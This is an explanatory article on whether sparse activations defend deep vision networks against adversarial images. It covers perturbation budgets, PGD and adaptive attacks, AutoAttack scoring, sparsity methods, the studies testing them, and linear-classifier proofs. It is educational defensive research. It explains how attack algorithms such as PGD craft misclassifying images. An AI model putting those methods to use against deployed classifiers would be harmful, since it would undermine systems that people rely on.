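# Sparse activations as a defence against adversarial images in deep vision networks

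## What is an adversarial image, and what is claimed for sparse activations?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The alteration usually means nothing to a human viewer. *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (Kim et al., 2020) shows three such pictures, which ResNet50, a common image classifier with 50 layers, labels as an ambulance, a flamingo and a cauliflower. The network's confidence is 0.99 for the flamingo and 1.0 for the other two, so a rule that rejected low-confidence answers would accept all three. Random noise, which isn't chosen for its effect on the network, seldom causes such errors. According to the forum post *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, people and networks still agree about what a picture shows even when it contains a lot of noise.

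One of the many proposed defences is to make the network's activations sparse. Activations are the numbers that the network's internal units output for a given image, and they are sparse when only a few units respond. Proponents argue that a small disturbance to the image then has few paths through the network, so most of it is lost before it reaches the decision. Judging this argument requires some terms from the study of attacks, because a weak attack can make a defence look strong.

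### What the attacker may change

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel. The classifier f uses x to compute a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial perturbation as a list of changes δ, from a permitted set, such that the highest-scoring class for x + δ differs from the correct label y. The permitted set is normally small enough that the true label stays the same, because a classifier that answers "dog" after someone paints a dog over a cat has made no mistake.

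The perturbation budget, ε, sets the size of that set, and researchers usually measure it in one of two ways. An L∞ budget lets an attacker change every number in the image, but none by more than ε. An L2 budget limits the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, lets an attacker shift every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use it to shift all 3,072 colour values in an image by about 2.3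 levels each, or to shift a single value by half the range. ImageNet, the other standard collection, has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and Croce and colleagues set its L∞ budget at 4/255.

A real attacker might rotate a picture, tint it or put a sticker on the object, and these changes don't fit neatly inside a small L∞ or L2 budget. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. This is still the most studied test, and nearly all the figures researchers quote for or against a defence refer to it.

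### How an attacker finds the change

In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the network, including its structure and weights, while in a black-box attack they can only submit images and observe the outputs. White-box attacks are the stricter test because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the hidden details.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It turns the machinery of training around. Training computes how the loss, a number that measures the network's error, depends on each weight, and then adjusts the weights to lower it. PGD computes how the loss depends on each pixel, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. For an L∞ budget, one step is

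xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel value, which shows how fast the loss changes with that value and in which direction. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each step moves every value up or down by the same amount α, whichever raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original image back to that limit, and keeps every value within the legal colour range. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a pixel value that starts from the original image and moves the same way each time reaches its limit after four steps. After that it can only stay there or move back, while the attack continues to adjust the others. Most versions start from a random point inside the budget and run for ten steps or many more. The L2 version divides the gradient by its length instead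 of taking its sign, and shrinks the total change whenever its length exceeds ε.

Gradient-based attacks need a gradient that points in a useful direction. Some defences spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial images, an effect called gradient masking. One early defence pushed activations into saturation, where changing a unit's input hardly changes its output, and gradient-based attacks stopped working. Brendel and Bethge's *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) traced the attacks' failure to numerical limits in computing the gradient. Such a failure is little evidence that no adversarial images exist within the budget.

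This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. If a defence has a step with no usable gradient, for example, an attacker might replace that step with a smooth approximation to compute the attack, then try the resulting image on the real network. Designing such attacks takes skill. Croce and colleagues report an observation by Tramèr and colleagues that new adaptive attacks broke several defences whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively.

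### How researchers keep score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead estimate it by attacking the images and measuring the share that the network still classifies correctly.

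The count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 clean images correctly and PGD finds adversarial versions of 4,000 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%. If a better attack then breaks another 1,500, the figure falls to 35%, though the network has not changed. The published figure for most defences therefore depends on the strength of the attack used. Certified methods instead prove that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. They yield lower bounds, which Croce and colleagues say often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks whose training did not include the certification.

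AutoAttack is an attempt to stop researchers from choosing a weak one. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- A version of PGD that sets its own step sizes and raises the cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss for classifiers.
- The same method with a different loss, built on the gaps between class scores and unaffected when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant.
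- A targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack needs no manual tuning, so results from different laboratories are comparable. When Croce and colleagues ran it on published defences, it almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. However, AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and a defence can interfere with all of them. The software displays a warning when its result appears unreliable, and the evaluators then ask for an adaptive attack.

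RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, and it had more than 120 evaluations in their 2021 figures. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones, still describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark. RobustBench admits only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and no standard test evaluates them reliably. The rules exclude some sparse-activation designs, such as networks that drop activations at random, because their outputs vary, and networks that compute a sparse description of each image with an iterative solver, because the solver is an optimisation loop. These designs have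 no leaderboard figure, so a reader has to examine the quality of the attacks used to test each one.

The defence that any newcomer has to beat is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest L(f(x + δ), y) over all permitted δ ]

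In practice, PGD approximates the inner search. At each stage, the training program attacks the current images, then trains on the attacked versions with their correct labels. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training pass, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. According to an article in Nautilus, this method also reduces accuracy on unaltered images and protects poorly against adversarial examples unlike those used in training.

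Robust networks tend to be less accurate on clean images. On the 2021 leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 network at the 8/255 budget had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, with extra training data. The best network without extra data reached 88.50% and 64.64%. Some theorists think the trade-off between the two accuracies is inherent, while others have looked for training methods that avoid it. Five years later, *VanillaBench* finds that the newest robust networks come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks than early ones did. The remaining gap is substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

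### Sparse activations and sparse weights

The Harvard thesis *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* describes sparsity as the idea that only a small fraction of neurons are active at any time. In an artificial network, this is called activation sparsity, and it means that only a small share of the units have nonzero outputs for any one image. The set of active units is called the support, and it differs from image to image. Weight sparsity means that many of the network's connection weights are zero for every image, as they are after pruning, which removes connections the network can do without.

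Suppose a layer of four units receives an image of two pixels, whose brightnesses, x₁ and x₂, are measured from mid-grey and so can be negative. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. In one version of the layer, the totals are x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, so all eight connections between pixels and units are present. In the other, they are x₁ + 2, x₂ + 2, 2 − x₁ and 2 − x₂, so each unit is connected to only one pixel.

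| Layer | Weights equal to zero | Activations for the image (1, 1) | Activations for the image (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connections present | 0 of 8 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| Half the connections pruned | 4 of 8 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1, 3 |

In the fully connected layer, one unit in four responds to each image, so its activations are sparse. The pruned layer has sparse weights, but all its units respond to both images.

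The two layers respond differently to an attack. If an attacker darkens the second pixel of the image (1, 1) by a tenth, to (1, 0.9), the fully connected layer outputs 1.9, 0.1, 0, 0. A previously inactive unit is now active, so the support has changed. In the pruned layer, the same attack changes the sizes of two activations but not which connections are missing, because pruning fixed those in advance. A network can have sparse activations, pruned connections, or both, so results about one property do not automatically apply to the other.

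### The exchange of 2021

A short argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, made the case for sparsity and most of the case against it. On 16 December 2021, a writer using the name bayesian_kitten published *Evidence Sets* there. The post, which its author labelled exploratory, collected findings from machine-learning papers about the kinds of solution that deep networks tend to learn.

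Its section on robustness suggested that adversarial examples might be inevitable. Part of the evidence was an experiment in which researchers separated the features a network uses into robust and brittle ones. The brittle features predict the class well, but people cannot see them and a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Networks trained on only the robust features resisted attack without special training, but were significantly less accurate. Networks trained on the brittle features did well on ordinary photographs, even though their training data looked like noise.

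A commenter replied that this section would not hold up, and called that a fairly confident bet. The commenter's claims were these:

- Adversarial examples are an accident of history: deep learning grew up on GPUs, the graphics processors that run most neural networks, and sparsity brings no speed advantage there.
- Attacks exploit noisy, overfitted internal representations, which nearly all networks learn because their designers almost never regularise the activations, that is, add a training penalty to keep them small or few.
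- Properly sparse weights and activations compress the signal and so filter out the noise.
- A network built this way can match the protection that biological vision has.
- The method is rare partly because there is little money in it, since few people worry about adversarial attacks apart from theorists and critics of deep learning.
- It is rare also because sparsity penalties, above all on activations, are expensive with current GPU hardware and software.

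The commenter said these views rested on a personal theory and their own experiments, but did not present the experiments. For theoretical and experimental support, the comment also linked to four papers that the commenter had found in a few minutes while writing. A year earlier, Kim et al. had published a related claim that they could mitigate adversarial changes by using sparsity and modelling cell-level biological mechanisms.

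A reply in defence of the post answered most of these points:

- Filtering noise is about the average case and an attack is the worst case; ordinary networks already filter random noise well.
- Human vision may be a poor model of robustness, given optical illusions, the doubled "the" that readers skip and the large objects that viewers fail to notice crossing a video.
- The linked papers often lacked adaptive attacks and showed minimal robustness even to weaker ones, and a defence as simple as Gaussian smoothing, a mild blur, would do much better.
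- Robustness seems to call for more complex networks, while sparsity leads towards simpler ones.
- GPUs do exploit some sparsity, and fast software exists for zeros that fall in regular blocks.
- Researchers moved on because sparsity offered little beyond some saving in memory and parameters, at the price of extra programming.

The disagreement about methods rests on a disagreement about what the attacker exploits. The commenter thinks it is noise, which a network could discard without losing accuracy. According to *Evidence Sets*, the attacker exploits features that help the network classify, so a filter strong enough to remove them would also make the network less accurate.

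For part of the exchange, the two sides were also discussing different kinds of sparsity. The commenter wanted both sparse weights and sparse activations, and singled out activations as the demanding part. The reply's remarks on complexity were based on pruning research, in which networks keep most of their accuracy after losing many connections at random. That research concerns weights, and does not settle what happens when all the connections remain but most of the units are inactive.

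## How are activations made sparse, and does a plain penalty make a network robust?

Pruning acts on connections, so making activations sparse requires other methods. Most image networks already use a simple one, the ReLU function, which set negative totals to zero in the four-unit layers above. To get more zeros than ReLU produces, designers can penalize activity during training or add a rule that removes the weaker activations every time the network runs.

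### Penalties, thresholds and top-k

The most common sparsity penalty is the L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of all the activations to the training loss:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · Σᵢ |aᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising any activation by 0.1 adds 0.1λ to the penalty, whether the unit was barely or strongly active before. Because this rate is constant, the penalty can reduce a weak activation to zero, unless the activation improves the classification enough to outweigh the penalty. A penalty on the squares of the activations reduces large values strongly but small ones hardly at all, so it tends to leave many small values that are not quite zero.

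The L1 penalty works only through the weights that training produces. Once training ends the penalty is gone, and the network runs like any other. The remaining tools change the activations while the network runs:

- Soft thresholding moves every activation towards zero by a fixed amount λ, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than λ. As a formula, S(a) = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0).
- Hard thresholding sets every activation of size λ or less to zero and leaves the others unchanged.
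- Top-k keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero.

The table applies each tool to a layer of six units.

| Tool | Activations | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReLU only) | 2.5, 0.3, 0, 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 5 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.01 | the same, with 0.01 × 4.8 = 0.048 added to the training loss | 5, until training changes the weights |
| Soft threshold, λ = 0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0.2, 0 | 3 |
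| Hard threshold, λ = 0.5 | 2.5, 0, 0, 1.2, 0.7, 0 | 3 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 2.5, 0, 0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 2 |

Soft thresholding an activation a gives the number z that minimises ½(z − a)² + λ|z|, where the first term keeps z close to a and the second is an L1 penalty. For positive z, the slope of this expression is z − a + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ. If a is positive but smaller than λ, the minimum is at z = 0. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, point out the same link for sparse coding, which describes an image as a sum of a few learned elements. If the elements are orthogonal, the best non-negative activation is ReLU(w·x − λ), where w holds the unit's weights. An ordinary ReLU unit with a negative constant can therefore do the thresholding.

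The tools react differently to small disturbances. If an attacker lowers an activation from 0.51 to 0.49, the hard threshold's output drops from 0.51 to zero, while the soft threshold's output drops only from 0.01 to zero. Top-k's output can also jump when two units near the cut-off swap ranks. Scaling all the activations equally, however, doesn't change which units top-k keeps. If all six activations in the table halve, the soft threshold leaves two active units instead of three, but top-2 keeps the same two as before. Researchers have also published top-k as a defence in its own right, under the name k-winners-take-all.

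### How a network can satisfy the penalty without useful sparsity

The L1 penalty measures the size of activations, and in a ReLU network size alone means little. Dividing a unit's total by a positive number c divides its output by c. Training can therefore shrink one layer's weights and constants, W and b, and enlarge the next layer's weights, V, with no effect on the result:

V · ReLU(Wx + b) = (cV) · ReLU((Wx + b)/c)

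With c = 100, the first row of the table becomes 0.025, 0.003, 0, 0.012, 0.007, 0.001. The penalty falls by 99%, but the same five units are active, the class scores are identical and every adversarial image still fools the network.

Sparse coding prevents this by fixing the length of each unit's weight vector. Bricken and colleagues tried the L1 penalty with and without that constraint. Without it, their network still became sparser, so it only partly evaded the penalty, but its units no longer learned the edge detectors that sparse coding normally finds. Penalising large weights throughout the network also helps, because the enlarged weights in the next layer are then penalised too.

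A dead unit gives zero for every image, and dead units are another easy way to lower the penalty. Suppose 900 units in a layer of 1,000 are dead and the other 100 respond to everything. The layer looks sparse because only 10% of its units are active on average, but the same 100 units are active for every image, so it computes exactly what a dense layer of 100 units would. To detect this, researchers need to count how often each unit responds, because the average share of active units doesn't show it.

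Bricken and colleagues looked for dead units in networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images. They varied λ from 0.00000001 to 0.0001, and stronger penalties killed every unit. Sparser networks generally had more dead units, whichever method had made them sparse. Dead units accounted for most of the sparsity under top-k but only part of it under the L1 penalty. The researchers warn that these counts also depend on the training algorithm, the learning rate and the number of images per training step.

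Top-k has trouble with dead units because a few units with large weights can win on every image, and the losers then stop learning. Bricken and colleagues phased the rule in gradually, lowering k from 10,000 to its final value over 500 passes through the data, and still ran into the problem. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, used a correction called boosting. Their program records dᵢ, the share of recent inputs for which unit i was among the winners, and multiplies the unit's activation by

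bᵢ = exp(β · (target share − dᵢ))

before choosing the winners. With a target of 10% and β at 1.5, a unit that won half the time competes at 55% of its true activation, and a unit that never won competes at 116%. The winners then pass on their true activations, so boosting affects only which units win.

### Sparsity without a penalty

Networks can also become sparse without an activation penalty, as Bricken and colleagues found when they added random noise to the training images. If a unit's total is 1 and noise raises it by 0.3, the output also rises by 0.3 and the error passes to later layers. If the total is −1, the same noise leaves the output at zero. Training on noisy images therefore favours units whose totals are well below zero most of the time and well above it when the units are needed. It also favours units that detect different features, since the noise in similar units would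 add up.

The effect of training with noise depends on the task. In a single-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 images using features another network had extracted, 66% of the units were active after ordinary training and 45% after training with moderate noise. Accuracy on held-out images rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. In a small language model with three layers, noise cut the share of active units in the middle layer from 18% to 2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Both networks stayed sparse after the researchers removed the noise partway through training.

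Noise training worked much less well on AlexNet, the only convolutional image network in the study. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 82% to between 54% and 65%, and the sparsity came from dead units. Other training algorithms removed most of the dead units but did not restore the accuracy. Noise training is therefore not yet a reliable way to make activations sparse in convolutional networks, the type used in most research on adversarial images.

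Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, become sparse even without noise. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted non-zero activations in the wide hidden layer inside each transformer block. About 50% are non-zero before training, because random weights give positive and negative totals equally often. After training, the average was 3.0% in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B/16, an image classifier. Every unit in the first such layer of T5 responded to some input, so dead units don't explain these figures. About 93.5% of the units in that layer responded to less than a tenth of the inputs.

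Natural data are not the cause either, or not the only one. When Li and colleagues trained ViT on random labels, or on images of pure noise, fewer than 10% of the units in every layer were active. They suspect the training process itself, and prove a result about its start. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to an active unit's total is

⟨vᵢ, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y⟩

where vⱼ holds the outgoing weights of unit j and y is the target. At the start the outgoing weights are random, average zero and are unrelated to each other or to y. All the terms then vanish on average except aᵢ times the squared length of vᵢ, which is positive. Lowering the activation therefore lowers the expected loss, simply because a unit with random outgoing weights adds error to the output. The proof stops applying once training has shaped the weights, though in practice the active share kept falling for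 a while and then levelled off.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) also reports sparse activations in several newer models that had gone through different kinds of further training. In that study, robustness means keeping accuracy when more activations are forced to zero, not resisting adversarial attacks.

Ordinary image transformers don't resist attacks without special training, which suggests that having a small share of active units isn't enough to stop an attack. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a ViT with no sparsity penalty classified 92.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when they were clean, but only 38.3% under attack. The comparison with Li and colleagues is loose because they had replaced ViT's usual activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU that rarely gives exact zeros, although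 the replacement hardly affected accuracy.

Sparsity could still be a useful defence, because these transformers may be sparse in the wrong places. Li and colleagues measured one hidden layer per block, but each block also has a shortcut that carries a dense signal around that layer, so a disturbance can bypass the sparse layer. This argument makes the claim for sparsity much narrower, since a robust network would need sparsity along every path from the image to the decision, or a kind of sparsity that ordinary training doesn't produce.

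### Tests of penalties and simple sparse layers

Ahmad and Scheinkman of Numenta, a company that applies ideas from neuroscience to neural networks, ran one of the best-known tests. They combined top-k and boosting with sparse weights. Their main network for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 700 units. During training, 8.7% of the outputs could be non-zero in the first convolutional layer, 29.3% in the second and 14.3% in the hidden layer. Only 30% of the hidden layer's weights were non-zero.

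The researchers added random noise to the images by turning up to half of the pixels nearly white. Across eleven noise levels, starting from none, the sparse network got 94% of answers right and a comparable dense one 88%. On clean digits alone, they were almost equally accurate, at 99.1% and 99.3%. On recordings of spoken digits with added noise, the sparse network gave 29% more correct answers than the dense one.

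Further variants help to separate the effect of sparse activations from that of sparse weights. When the hidden layer had sparse activations and all its weights, the network still scored 91% on the noisy digits. With sparse weights and dense activations in that layer, it scored 64%, well below the fully dense network. Most of the robustness to noise therefore seems to come from sparse activations. Li and colleagues found a smaller gain when they kept only the top 128 of the 3,072 activations in each of ViT's hidden layers. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise rose from 39.5% to 42.3%, and clean accuracy was unchanged.

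Neither result is about attacks. Ahmad and Scheinkman's explanation is that two sparse patterns rarely overlap by chance when there are many units. If two patterns each use 2 units out of 10, the chance that they use the same pair is 1 in 45, and with 100 units it is 1 in 4,950. But an attacker chooses how to change the image, so the overlap is no longer left to chance. For example, suppose a unit adds up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, using weights that are equal in size but can differ in sign. Random shifts of ±ε in those values mostly cancel, while shifts that match the signs of the weights all add up, and change the total by about 55 times as much as random shifts typically do.

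The closest thing to an attack on Numenta's design is an informal report by a user of the company's forum, in a discussion of the paper *How Can We Be So Dense?*. The user rebuilt the method and tested it with two repeated gradient-sign attacks, which are closely related to PGD. On MNIST, top-k with boosting protected the network, but so did dropout, a common training method that switches units off at random. On CIFAR-10, with an 11-layer convolutional network called VGG11, the protection was "barely anything, like 2%". The user saw no gradient masking, so the plain attack didn't need adapting, and images made to fool an ordinary network also fooled the sparse one. The report states no perturbation budget and shouldn't carry much weight, but it illustrates how a defence can appear to work on MNIST and give almost no protection on colour photographs.

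The same user's noise tests support boosting. With Gaussian noise at half strength on MNIST, a plain network scored 86%, top-k alone 57%, and top-k with boosting 93%. A rule that keeps few units active can evidently make a network more fragile if it always selects the same ones.

In *Regularization and Sparsity for Adversarial Robustness and Stable Attribution* (2020), Schwartz, Alparslan and Kim tested sparse regularisation on CIFAR-10 with several network designs and attacks. They also checked whether attribution maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a decision, stayed stable. They report that sparse representations gave some protection and stability. Their abstract describes varied attacks but none designed against the penalty, and it gives no figure for the protection. The study is a reason to test the idea further, but it provides little evidence of how a penalty would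 fare against a determined attacker.

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) describes an earlier defence, a penalty that favours saturated units. A ReLU unit is saturated when it outputs zero, so the penalty favours inactive units, much as L1 does. The experiments used three-layer networks and a small convolutional network on MNIST, with adversarial images made from the test set. Brendel and Bethge later criticised the defence for spoiling the gradients used to make such images. High accuracy on the images is therefore convincing only if the attack's gradients were sound.

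Sparser activations can accompany overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. In *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) trained a simple convolutional network and three well-known deeper ones, VGG16, ResNet50 and Xception, on CIFAR-100. Activations became sparser at about the time each network began to overfit, often slightly before. The commenter in the 2021 exchange had expected the opposite association, arguing that attacks exploit overfitted representations and that sparsity would correct them.

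They then added a penalty against sparsity to the simple network. The network's best test accuracy rose from 38.5% to 51.2%, and it showed no overfitting over 300 passes through the data. An L1 penalty on the weights reduced accuracy to 32.7%, but this isn't direct evidence of how an L1 penalty on activations would perform. The study didn't test any adversarial attacks.

Huesmann and colleagues measure sparsity by how unevenly activation is spread across units, rather than by counting zeros. They take each unit's total before ReLU, convert the totals at each image position into shares that add up to one, and calculate how unevenly the shares are spread. The conversion is sensitive to scale. For four units with totals of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the measure gives 0.11, but for totals of 10, 0, 0 and 0 it gives 0.75, close to the maximum for four units, although the same unit is active in both cases.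 Some of the rise in sparsity they observed may therefore come from activations growing larger during training. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that sparser activations mean less overfitting.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* reports the closest recent test of a penalty. It used group lasso, which penalises all the weights of a unit together and so tends to remove whole units for every image. Mild settings barely changed the ViT's robust and clean accuracy, but the strongest setting reduced robust accuracy from 38.3% to 11.1% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 82.9%. Group lasso deliberately produces something like dead units, so the decline suggests that this kind of sparsity can harm robustness, but it doesn't show what happens in networks whose active units differ from image to image.

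Two papers study sparsity and robustness, but neither tests sparse activations. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that a network with sparse weights did better than a dense one under PGD. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes the gradient with respect to the image sparser.

There seems to be no strong study from 2025 or 2026 that trains an image network with an L1 penalty on its activations and then attacks it with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A ReLU network trained this way would normally meet RobustBench's rules. The evaluators would mainly have to find images on which so many units are inactive that the gradient disappears, and attack those by other means.

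## Why might sparsity filter out an attack, and what can be proved?

In the 2021 exchange, one side argued that sparsity stops attacks because it filters out noise, and the other replied that noise is an average case while an attack is the worst case. For a linear classifier, the effects of noise and of an attack are both easy to calculate, and the calculation shows when sparsity reduces the worst case. The proofs for more realistic models build on this calculation.

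### Random noise and the worst case

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score w·x, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. A change δ to the image shifts the score by w·δ. Under an L∞ budget of ε, an attacker can maximise each term of that sum separately, by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative. The largest possible shift is therefore

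ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

A single PGD step of size ε finds this change, because the gradient of a linear score is simply w.

Now suppose each input value moves up or down by ε at random. The shifts average zero, and because the moves are independent, their variances add. The typical size of the total shift is the square root of that sum:

√( Σᵢ ε²wᵢ² ) = ε‖w‖₂

A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 input values. If the weights all have size 1/32 but differ in sign, their absolute values add up to 32 and their Euclidean length is 1. With ε at 0.03, random noise typically shifts the score by 0.03, while an attacker can shift it by 0.96. If the clean score is 0.5, the shift from noise would have to be about 17 times its typical size to change the class, while the attacker can produce almost twice the shift needed.

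When the weights are equal in size, a worst-case perturbation changes the output √N times as much as typical noise does, where N is the number of inputs, so larger images favour the attacker.

The result changes if the classifier uses only 32 of the 1,024 inputs. The table also includes an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5, who can shift the score by at most 0.5‖w‖₂.

| Inputs used | Largest shift, L∞ budget 0.03 | Typical shift from noise of ±0.03 | Largest shift, L2 budget 0.5 |
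|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

Using only K of N inputs multiplies the largest L∞ shift by K/N, here 1/32. It multiplies typical noise and the largest L2 shift by √(K/N), or about 1/5.7. Using fewer inputs can therefore reduce both noise and the effect of an attack, and it reduces the L∞ attack more than the noise, although the 2021 reply was right that filtering noise is different from stopping an attack.

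The benefit depends on which inputs contribute to the clean score. If the score of 0.5 comes entirely from the 32 inputs that remain, it stays at 0.5, and a shift of 0.03 can't reverse it. If all 1,024 inputs contribute equally, the clean score drops to about 0.016, and a shift of 0.03 is again enough to change the class. Discarding inputs at random therefore gives no benefit on average against an L∞ attack, because it reduces the clean score and the attack's shift by the same factor.

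### Keeping only the largest coefficients

Many images can be described by a small number of simple patterns, though few can be reduced to a handful of pixels. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) bases a defence on this. It treats an image as a sum of wavelets, which are small patterns of light and dark at different positions and scales. Each pattern ψₖ has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and its coefficient, ψₖ·x, measures how much of it the image x contains. The defence calculates all N coefficients, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the image for the classifier. This is in effect a top-k layer with fixed weights, so the paper's proofs concern sparse activations, but only at the network's input.

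The argument requires that the attack leaves the support unchanged, so that the defence keeps the same K patterns before and after it. Suppose the image is exactly K-sparse, meaning that all its other coefficients are zero, and let c be the size of its smallest non-zero coefficient. By the calculation above, an L∞ attack can move the coefficient of pattern ψₖ by at most ε‖ψₖ‖₁. At worst, the smallest kept coefficient falls by this much while a zero coefficient rises by as much, so the two cannot change places if

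c > 2ε · (the largest ‖ψₖ‖₁ of any pattern)

If every pattern were a single pixel, ‖ψₖ‖₁ would be 1, and with ε at 0.03 the smallest kept coefficient would have to exceed 0.06. A pattern with equal weights on all 1,024 pixels has a ‖ψₖ‖₁ of 32, which raises the threshold to 1.92. Compact patterns are therefore much safer. Marzi and colleagues expect wavelets to work better than the discrete cosine transform, whose patterns are waves across the whole image.

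An attack that changes the support can do extra damage. In the single-pixel case, suppose the smallest kept coefficient is 0.04. With a budget of 0.03 per pixel, the attacker can lower it to 0.01 and raise an empty pixel to 0.03. The defence then keeps the wrong pixel and deletes the right one, which removes the full 0.04 of real signal and adds 0.03 of false signal.

If the support holds, the only part of the attack that reaches the classifier is the part that lies along the K kept patterns. To find its effect, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, treat the classifier's weights as independent random numbers with zero mean and median and an average size of μ. Without the defence, the largest shift is close to Nεμ. Now consider an attacker who knows the weights but ignores the defence, and so still uses ε · sign(w). The average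 contribution of each kept pattern is

ε · E[ (ψₖ · sign(w)) (ψₖ · w) ] = ε · Σₘ ψₖ[m]² · E|wₘ| = εμ

Here E denotes an average over the random weights, and ψₖ[m] is the pattern's value at pixel m. Products of different weights average to zero, and the squares of a pattern's values add up to 1. The K patterns contribute about Kεμ in total, so the defence reduces the shift to about K/N of its undefended size. The researchers prove that the actual shift, divided by K, approaches εμ as K and N grow.

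An attacker who knows the defence can do better by matching the signs of P(w), the part of the weight vector that lies along the kept patterns. This is the best attack, and it shifts the score by ε‖P(w)‖₁. It gains nothing when the patterns are single pixels, but it can gain a lot when they are wide. In the example with 1,024 inputs and randomly signed weights, P(w) typically has a length of about 0.18. The absolute values of its entries can then add up to as much as 5.7, which allows a shift of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for an attacker who ignores the defence and 0.96 when there is no defence. For compact patterns, whose ‖ψₖ‖₁ grows no faster than the logarithm of N, the researchers prove that the defence reduces the shift at least to the order of K/N times some power of log N. The factor K/N without the logarithmic term therefore applies to an attacker who has not adapted to the defence.

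Assuming random weights also favours the defence, because training tends to place weight on the patterns that images contain. If a trained classifier's weights lay along the kept patterns, P(w) would equal w, and the defence would not weaken the attack.

The experiments used MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The linear classifier distinguished 3s from 7s and kept 2% of the coefficients, while a four-layer convolutional network recognised all ten digits and kept 3.5%.

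| Classifier | Attack | ε | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ignores the defence | 0.1 | 0.25% | 98.37% |
| Linear | Takes the defence into account | 0.1 | 0.25% | 95.37% |
| Network | Single gradient-sign step | 0.2 | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Network | Single step built on a linear model of the network | 0.2 | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Network | PGD with 100 random starts | 0.2 | 5.12% | 61.04% |

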